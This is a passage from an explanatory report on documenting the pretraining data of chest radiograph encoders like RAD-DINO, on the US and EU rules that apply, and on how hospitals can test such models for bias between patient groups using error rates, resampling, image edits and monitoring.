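The dates of pretraining images matter because diseases and imaging equipment change. For example, an encoder trained only on images from before 2020 has had no training on COVID-19 cases.

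Totals alone can hide a spurious correlation. Suppose two encoders each learned from 10,000 radiographs, of which 5,000 were bedside images and 5,000 showed pneumonia. In the first encoder's data, 4,500 of the bedside images showed pneumonia, compared with 2,500 in the second's. Only the first encoder could learn to use the bedside view as a sign of pneumonia. The record should therefore break down the labels by site, view and patient group.

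For a student trained by distillation, the developer should also record the teacher's training data, the weight given to the teacher's predictions, and the images used for distillation. For a fine-tuned model, the developer should state which layers changed and how many images were used, since both affect how much of the teacher's bias could have survived.

A complete record of where pretraining data came from can show which patient groups and image cues to test, but a hospital still needs a performance test to learn whether the model works for its patients.

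### A sample record for RAD-DINO

The sample below takes its information about the radiographs from Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO*. RAD-DINO started from a general encoder called DINOv2, whose training Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) describe in *DINOv2*.

| Entry | First stage: everyday images | Second stage: chest radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 142 million images | 882,775 images; **gap:** number of patients |
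| Sites and countries | Collected from the web; **gap:** countries | Five public collections: 80% of images from the United States, 15% from Spain, 5% from Brazil |
| Dates | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Patient attributes | Not applicable | **Gap** |
| Equipment and views | Not applicable | Images resized so that the shorter side is 518 pixels; **gap:** machines and views |
| Labels | None used in training | None used in training, but used to choose the final version |
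| Exclusions | Near-copies of images in common test sets | Validation and test images used for MAIRA, another Microsoft model |
| Overlap | **Gap:** no public image list | Full image list |
| Version | dinov2-base, distilled from a larger DINOv2 network | Public version, saved after 35,000 training steps |

Many gaps in the last column are fairly easy to fill. Dates are often available elsewhere, and the auditors of Google's encoder, for instance, report that their CheXpert images date from October 2002 to July 2017. Researchers with access to the collections can use the image list to look up patients' age and sex. About two thirds of the images come from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which also list race for many patients. The machines may remain unknown, because most public collections don't document them.

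Microsoft trained RAD-DINO without labels for 100,000 steps and released the version from step 35,000, which it chose by training small classifiers on labelled validation images. The diseases and patients in those images therefore influenced which encoder hospitals received, and describing RAD-DINO only as trained without labels omits this influence.

The version entry also distinguishes between encoders trained on different data. The encoder in the original RAD-DINO paper was trained on 838,000 images, some of them private, whereas the public one was trained only on public collections. A hospital using the public encoder would misreport its training data if it relied on the paper.

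Microsoft added the image list and the note on exclusions by editing RAD-DINO's existing model card, which shows that a supplier can improve its documentation after releasing a model. Microsoft also warns in the card that RAD-DINO may be biased towards the populations in its training data, and states that the model is for research only.

### What reporting guidelines cover

Most guidelines cover either datasets or finished models, so they can miss a pretrained encoder used inside another model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) and the STANDING Together recommendations (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) cover datasets. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) covers models. CLAIM 2024 (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues) is a checklist for imaging studies, and TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for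 prediction model studies. FUTURE-AI (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on healthcare AI from design to use.

| Guideline | Data for the clinical task | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Origin, dates, groups, labelling | The same, if somebody writes a datasheet for the pretraining set |
| STANDING Together | Who is included or missing, and how attributes were recorded | The same, if the dataset's creators follow the recommendations |
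| Model cards | A section on training data | Covered in the encoder's own card, if it has one |
| CLAIM 2024 | Sources, exclusions, processing, missing data, labels | Source of the starting weights |
| TRIPOD+AI | Sources, dates, number and location of centres | No separate item |
| FUTURE-AI | Patient attributes and possible sources of bias | General advice on documentation |

"Datasheets for Datasets," by Gebru and colleagues, includes questions that work well for pretraining data, such as "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" and "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" But a datasheet describes a whole dataset, so it can't show which of the images a particular encoder was trained on.

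Mitchell and colleagues expect model cards to give less detail about training data than about test data. They accept that a full description of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and ask for at least the distribution of relevant groups. RAD-DINO's model card omits even this distribution, although it is otherwise more informative than most.

CLAIM comes closest to covering the teacher directly, since authors who use transfer learning should state where the starting weights came from. They must describe their own few hundred radiographs in detail, but for the million or more images behind the starting weights, they can just write "ImageNet". Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should describe the data used to develop a model, and many will take this to mean only the data for the clinical task.

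Hospitals can also ask vendors to complete a standard form. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*, the Coalition for Health AI has released a free model card template that covers training data, known risks and efforts to reduce bias. A hospital that uses it should ask for a separate entry on each pretrained model in the product, because the vendor may otherwise describe only the last stage of training.

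### How often developers disclose data origins

Surveys have found large gaps even in the data that guidelines cover. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined 23 public collections of chest radiographs. Most reported age and sex, but only two reported race or ethnicity and one reported insurance. A developer who pretrains on one of the 21 collections without race or ethnicity data can't report that information.

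Companies disclose less about their products. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) reviewed public summaries of 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients studied, and 81.6% didn't give their age. In Europe, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documents for 14 radiology products on transparency. The median score was 29%, and training data was among the main gaps. Companies may have given regulators more than they published, so these results measure only what a hospital can find out.

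Published studies are often incomplete too. Lotfinia and colleagues collected 22 studies that reported performance by patient group, and only nine gave enough data to test whether the differences between groups could be due to chance. They chose the studies to cover different kinds of imaging, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

None of these surveys counted pretraining data separately. Developers of clinical models probably disclose it less often than data for the clinical task, because they may never have had access to it.

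### United States rules

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for AI-enabled devices. For devices that use a pretrained model, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify the pretraining data and explain how they obtained the model. The request therefore covers encoders from other companies, although it is addressed to the device manufacturer rather than the encoder's developer.

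The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finalising it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even final guidance is a recommendation, so a manufacturer may satisfy the agency in another way. Manufacturers' submissions are also largely confidential, and hospitals may never see them. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but that consultation creates no duties.

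A separate federal rule from 2024 covers certified health record software. Since January 2025, developers of this software have had to give users access to information about the predictive tools they supply with it, including who was in the training data and how representative those patients were. The rule has no separate entry for pretraining data, and it doesn't cover an imaging model that a hospital buys from another company and connects itself. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals should check whether they still apply.

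### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act will require much more, but its main duties don't yet apply to medical devices. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, an AI device counts as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. The manufacturer must then comply with both laws.

Article 10 requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how they labelled it, and to check it for biases that could harm people. The data must also suit the place where the system will be used. These duties were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

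Devices already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the encoder would probably count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that month, only one standard for high-risk systems was available, and it covers quality management.

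#### Encoders from another company

Under the AI Act, a device manufacturer that uses a third party's encoder must describe this "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" in its technical documentation, along with the origin of the training data. Article 25(4) requires the encoder's supplier to agree in writing to provide the information the manufacturer needs. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

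Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from Article 25(4), unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Google distributes its encoder under its own terms of use and Microsoft distributes RAD-DINO under a research licence, so neither company is likely to qualify.

The hospital may still learn little about the training data, because the technical documentation goes to authorities and assessment bodies. Users get instructions, which have to cover the training data only where appropriate. A hospital that wants a full record should ask for one in the purchase contract.

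#### The public summary of training content

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content used for training. A chest radiograph encoder is unlikely to be covered, because the European Commission's guidelines describe general-purpose models as typically able to generate text, images or video, and trained with more than 10²³ computing operations.

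RAD-DINO generates none of these. Microsoft reports that training took 2,560 hours on A100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision used. That gives

2,560 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹

operations, about a thirty-fifth of the threshold, without counting the earlier training of DINOv2. A larger medical model that writes reports could be covered.

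#### A proposal to exempt medical devices

The duties for medical devices may change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the act's first annex (quoted in CPME, 2026). According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, this would exempt AI devices from the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later.

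The July 2026 amendment made this move only for machinery. The proposal for medical devices is part of a separate revision of device law, and the Council of the EU reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. As of December 2026, a manufacturer still has to plan for August 2028, but can't be sure that Article 10 will ever apply to its devices.

### Objections to fuller records

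Suppliers may object that detailed records endanger patients' privacy. If a table shows one Asian woman over 80 at a small hospital in a given year, somebody might recognise her. The developer can avoid this by combining years or writing "fewer than 10", from which a hospital can still see that the encoder was trained on almost nobody from that group. Image lists for public collections carry little extra risk because they contain only coded file names. For private images, the supplier can compare them with the public test sets and publish the number of matches.

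Privacy law may also limit the collection of race data. The 2026 European amendment allows manufacturers and hospitals to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A European hospital relying on this provision could therefore do its own check of a model for bias, but could not send its patients' race records to the vendor.

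Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold images than to withhold a description of them, because a competitor can't rebuild an encoder from the number of patients at each site. Some of the details may already be public. Google's documentation doesn't name the private hospitals, but Uddin and Sellergren named Northwestern Medicine and Apollo Hospitals as the partners for the first version in 2022. If a contract prevents disclosure, the supplier should write "withheld" in the record so that a hospital can tell withheld information from unknown information. The supplier can still give the details to the device manufacturer or a regulator in confidence.

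The objection about race categories is harder to answer because they differ between countries and many hospitals don't record race. Converting everything to American categories would create false precision. It is better to publish each site's original categories, state whether patients or staff chose them, and keep unknown values separate. When Masroor and colleagues compared White patients with everyone else, for example, the second group probably included many people of unknown race. Where a site has no race data, the developer can still report age, sex and whatever the site records about access to care.

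## Testing a pretrained model on local patients

A hospital can judge a pretrained model by measuring its error rates for each group of local patients, using patients whose images were not used to train it. To learn whether the teacher widens the differences between groups, the hospital also has to repeat the measurement with other teachers on the same patients.

### The test sequence

1. Write down the clinical task, the patient groups to compare and the rule for setting the threshold, such as 80% sensitivity for pneumothorax on the validation images.
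2. Set aside test patients who are absent from the pretraining data, and have radiologists label their images without seeing the model's output.
3. Train the same small classifier on frozen features from the candidate encoder, an encoder trained on everyday images and an encoder with random weights.
4. Fine-tune the first two encoders in full and, if there are enough images, train a network from scratch.
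5. Run every model on the test patients and calculate sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC for each group, with intervals.
6. Change suspected markers in the images and see whether the predictions change.
7. Run the chosen model on new patients without showing doctors the results, then keep monitoring it in use.

The hospital sets the threshold rule before testing because, if it picks a threshold after seeing the results, it can pick one that makes the groups look equal. Each encoder needs its own threshold, set by the same rule, since a score of 0.6 may mean different things for different classifiers.

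All of a patient's images belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the supplier doesn't publish a list of the images used to train the encoder, the hospital can test on patients first X-rayed after the encoder's release, who can't have been in its training data. A hospital with 500 labelled radiographs has enough to train a small classifier but far too few to also measure how it performs on each patient group, so it will usually need more labels for testing than for training.

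If the gap between groups is about the same with all three encoders, a different teacher is unlikely to remove it, and the hospital should look at its labels, its threshold and its mix of patients. If the gap is clearly larger with the candidate encoder, the hospital has a reason to choose another. If full fine-tuning then shrinks the gap, local training can correct at least part of the problem. The random encoder will probably rank patients poorly, so it is useful as a baseline for the gap but not for clinical use. Fine-tuning results vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs.

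Local testing would not establish bias transfer, because public encoders differ in more than their training data. Only a comparison that changes just the training data can show what those data contributed. Few hospitals could pretrain matched pairs of encoders, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, but a hospital choosing between products doesn't need to know why one is worse for its patients.

When comparing two encoders, the hospital should test both on the same patients and calculate how much the gap changes from one to the other. This change is more reliable than either gap alone.

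### Sample size and small groups

Suppose a model raises false alarms for 20% of patients in one group and 26% in another. Each group has 500 patients without the finding, with one image each. The difference is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80/500 + 0.26 × 0.74/500) = 0.027

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1 to 11 points. With 100 patients per group, the standard error rises to 0.059 and the interval runs from about −6 to 18 points. The same observed difference is then compatible with no gap, a small gap in the other direction, or a gap large enough to make the model unacceptable.

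If the true difference between two groups is 6 points, a test with 100 patients per group will find it significant only about 17% of the time. With 500 per group, the chance rises to 62%, and reaching 80% takes about 770 per group. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because only patients with the finding count. If 5% of a group's 500 patients have a pneumothorax, the sensitivity estimate for that group is based on only 25 people, and an estimate of 80% could be off by 16 points in either direction.

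A result of "no significant difference" is almost uninformative for a small group, so the confidence interval should always appear next to it. To narrow the interval, the hospital can collect more years of data or ask hospitals with similar patients and equipment to run the same test. Merging several small groups also narrows the interval, but it can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

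#### Several images per patient

The calculation above assumes one image per patient. If some patients have several, the hospital should resample whole patients:

1. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every image of each patient drawn, as often as the patient appears.
3. Recalculate the difference between the groups.
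4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Repeated images matter most for false positive rates. In Lotfinia and colleagues' chest radiograph models, the gap in false positive rates expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large when they resampled patients as when they treated images as independent. For AUROC, the factor was 1.18. If a factor of 2.1 applied to the example, 500 images per group would give about as much precision as 113 independent ones.

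#### Gaps that arise by chance

When groups are small, chance can produce a large gap between the best and worst. If the true false positive rate were 20% in every group and each had 100 patients without findings, the observed gap would average about 4.5 points between two groups and 8 points between the best and worst of four. With 500 such patients in each group, these gaps would be about 2 and 4 points. Adding groups widens the expected gap even if the model doesn't change.

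A useful report therefore states the smallest gap that would have counted as significant. Lotfinia and colleagues put this threshold for AUROC differences between race groups at 0.082 in a typical Boston model and 0.065 in a typical Stanford model, before correcting for multiple tests.

Many comparisons create a similar problem. A hospital that tests 13 findings for four patient attributes with three measures makes 156 comparisons, and about eight of them will have a *p* value below 0.05 even if there are no real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results called significant. It sorts the *m* values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position *k*, for which

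*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

The last result whose *p* value falls within its limit counts as significant, as do all those before it. With five *p* values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.029, 0.045 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The fourth would have passed without the correction. A hospital with few patients would do better to name two or three important comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

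### Balancing age and disease frequency

A hospital can also balance its test set, as Glocker and colleagues did by drawing images with replacement until the race groups matched in size, age and disease frequency. The table shows their false positive rates in percent before and after balancing. A false positive for "no finding" means the model missed an abnormality.

| Task and collection | White, original | White, balanced | Black, original | Black, balanced |
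|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19 | 20 | 25 | 21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 21 | 21 | 16 | 18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22 | 22 | 15 | 16 |

Balancing removed most or all of the gap for "no finding", but most of the effusion gap remained in Boston and more than half remained at Stanford. At Stanford, the model still detected a smaller share of effusions in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%).

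Glocker and colleagues also tested the network trained in Boston on Stanford patients, and the one trained at Stanford on Boston patients. At Stanford, the false positive rate for "no finding" in Black patients was 23% with either network, and in Boston it was 25% with either. They suggest that the mix of test patients causes these gaps. A hospital can run the same check with any model trained elsewhere. This check isn't conclusive, because both networks learned from labels produced in a similar way and could share errors.

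Balancing can make results look more precise than they are, because it copies images without adding patients. The Stanford test set had only 312 "no finding" images of Black patients, and the 95% interval for sensitivity on those images ran from 80 to 88%. After balancing, it ran from 80 to 82%, because the calculation treated the copies as new images. The hospital can avoid this by resampling its original patients first and balancing each resample separately.

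A balanced test describes a population that doesn't exist at the hospital. The report should also include the unbalanced rates, because if younger patients in one group receive more wrong results, those errors are real whatever the explanation. Balancing also can't correct wrong labels, as Glocker and colleagues point out, or differences the hospital didn't balance, such as how often staff X-ray a group at the bedside.

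Comparing groups within the same X-ray view and age band is more direct, because every patient counts only once. But two views and four age bands divide 500 patients into eight sets of about 60. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, the average race gap in AUROC needed to reach significance, before correction, rose from 0.066 when groups were compared within hospitals to 0.143 when they were compared within hospital, view and age band. In the narrowest comparison, typically only 258 of the 1,000 resamples still had images with and without the finding in every group. A smaller hospital should hold constant only the factor that differs most between its groups.

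### Changing a suspected marker

A model can have equal error rates and still rely on a clue that will cause errors later. The hospital can check for this by changing only that clue in an image and seeing whether the prediction changes. A site label is easy to test, since anyone with image-editing software can copy the letters from one radiograph onto another. Pasting a neutral patch of the same size in the same corner of a second copy shows how much any change to that corner affects the prediction.

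The test result is the share of images whose scores cross the threshold, reported separately for each patient group. If the hospital runs the test with all its encoders, it can also see whether the candidate is unusually sensitive to the label.

The hospital first needs to know which image features the model might use as shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a model to tell normal from abnormal CheXpert radiographs and ranked the visual concepts that influenced its answers. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which corresponded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

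#### Comparisons on real images

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on medical devices is to compare its performance on real images with and without them. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on MedCLIP's frozen features to detect pneumothorax. Its AUROC was 0.840 on images with chest drains and 0.812 on images without them. The corresponding figures for an earlier network they cite were 0.940 and 0.770.

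The small gap for MedCLIP is only partly reassuring, because software had labelled whether patients without a pneumothorax had drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of these images and found drains in three that were marked as having none. A hospital that relies on automatic device labels should first check a sample by eye.

#### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

Images that show only the clue or only the disease may be too rare for a comparison. In CANDID-PTX, only 1% of the radiographs show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test set contained 16 such images. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made 628 more with an image generator. They marked the collapsed region for the generator to replace with normal lung and the drain for it to leave unchanged.

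A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX correctly classified 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. None of the edited images was supposed to show a pneumothorax, so the classifier raised false alarms on about 82% of them. To check whether poor editing had caused this, the researchers ran the same images through a second network, trained to outline both the collapsed lung and the drain. It was right on 81.7% of them, so the drain probably caused most of the first network's failures.

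They found an even larger drop for COVID-19, where all the positive training images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. After they edited out the signs of disease but kept the markings of the source, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5%. A control network trained on positive and negative images from the same source scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones.

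#### When the editor is biased

Image generators also learn from biased datasets. Using an ordinary editing method to remove the pneumothorax also removed the drain, so Pérez-García and colleagues had to protect the drain. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier still detected support devices after the researchers had edited them out. The researchers attribute this to the link between devices and effusion in the training data, but traces of the devices could also have remained in the images.

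In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added a single finding to normal radiographs and ran them through four pretrained models. In all four, this also raised the scores for other findings. With ELIXR-B, one of Google's encoders, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Two readers judged 93% of the edited images realistic, though this figure may be too high because they saw no unedited images for comparison. For most of the other findings the researchers requested, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of images, so a higher score for an enlarged heart was often correct.

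Some changes affect the whole image, so they can't be confined to a marked area. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edited radiographs to look as if they had been taken from the other direction. They trained ten classifiers on data with increasingly strong planted links between the view and pleural effusion. Changing the view altered 11% of predictions when there was no planted link and 47% when the link was strongest. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers and did not clearly reveal their reliance on the view.

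The 11% matters for a hospital's own test because even a model without the planted shortcut changed some of its answers. When Xing and colleagues checked the editor, a separate classifier agreed with the original effusion label on only 73% of the images after the view changed, so some edits may have added or removed an effusion. The hospital needs a comparison model that doesn't rely on the clue, and a radiologist should check a sample of the edits.

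### Preset limits in the MIDRC challenge

A hospital also has to decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. A challenge run by the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) in the United States shows how much the conclusion can depend on this limit. Nine teams built models to score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 24 on bedside radiographs, and the test set had 814 patients. In *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025) compared the models' results for 12 patient groups with those for the largest group in the same category, such as White patients for race.

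They used three definitions of bias:

- a statistically significant difference in weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the radiologists over the whole scale and is 1 for perfect agreement
- a difference in sensitivity of more than 10 percentage points, with scores above 4 counting as moderate or severe disease
- an average of more than 10 points when the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate are added and halved

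| Model | Weighted kappa | Groups flagged by kappa | Groups flagged by sensitivity | Groups flagged by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.884 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Runner-up | 0.874 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ninth place | 0.74 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The winner was the only unbiased model by the first definition, but only the runner-up was unbiased by the other two. The definitions can give different results because a model's scores can match radiologists' closely over the whole scale and still put many patients from one group just below the cut-off.

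A rule based on significance rarely flags a small group, because the group's confidence interval is wide, whereas a fixed limit on the estimate easily flags one, because the estimate varies so much. The test set included 31 Asian patients, of whom about 11 would have had moderate or severe disease if it was as common among them as among the other patients. A different model result for one of those 11 would change the group's sensitivity by 9 points, which is nearly as much as the fixed limit allows.

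Drukker and colleagues applied the 10-point limits to the median of their resampled estimates. They acknowledge that requiring the whole 95% interval to lie within the limits would generally have let them rule out bias only for ethnicity and for a combined grouping by race and ethnicity. They also did not correct for multiple comparisons, because they considered the study exploratory. Findings that recurred across models are more convincing than any single flag. Seven of the nine models had sensitivity more than 10 points lower for Black patients, and seven did for patients under 30.

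The teams started from different pretrained networks, including ones trained on CheXpert and on everyday photographs. They also chose their own methods and extra data, so the challenge can't show whether the teachers caused any of the differences.

For each group, a hospital could pass the model if the whole interval lies within the limit, fail it if the whole interval lies outside the limit, and otherwise call the result undecided. In the earlier example, a limit of 10 points would leave the result undecided with either 100 or 500 patients per group. Even if the observed difference were zero, a pass would require about 125 patients without the finding in each group for the false positive rate, and about 125 with it for sensitivity. The hospital must also decide what to do while a group's result is undecided, such as having a radiologist read all the group's images first.

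### Monitoring and retesting

A model that passes a local test can still fail later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals often check models by hand, at irregular intervals, and only for average performance, which can miss a decline in one patient group.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a more systematic approach. Each model first runs in silent mode, in which it processes new images but doctors don't see the results, so radiologists' reports stay independent of its output. The platform records every input and output with the model version. A label for each model lists its performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity and imaging protocol, the date of the last validation and the conditions for an update.

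Measuring true error rates requires new labels, which take time. Meanwhile, the hospital can track the share of images the model classifies as positive. If that share is usually 10% and a group has 400 images from different patients each month, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors above the usual share would go off above 14.5%. With only 40 images a month, the limit would be 24%, so small groups need to be tracked over longer periods.

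The wide limit keeps false alarms rare. A hospital that checks eight groups every month makes 96 checks a year. With a limit of 1.96 standard errors, about five of those checks would raise an alarm by chance, but a limit of three standard errors would produce about one false alarm every four years. A flu outbreak could also raise the share, so an alarm doesn't prove a fault. After an alarm, radiologists should reread a random sample of the group's images, including ones the model called negative.

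Some changes should trigger a retest without waiting for an alarm.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New encoder version | Train the classifier again, reset the threshold and repeat the whole test |
| New X-ray machine or processing software | Error rates and marker tests on the new images |
| New clinic, patient population or use | Threshold and error rates for each group |
| New definition of the finding | Labels for the test images, then the error rates |

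A hospital can easily overlook a new encoder version. The new version may still return 768 numbers per image, so the old classifier will run without an error, but those numbers may no longer mean the same thing. The hospital can detect such a change by storing the features of a hundred radiographs and regularly running the same images through the encoder. If the features change by more than rounding error, the hospital should stop using the classifier until it has repeated the test on local patients.
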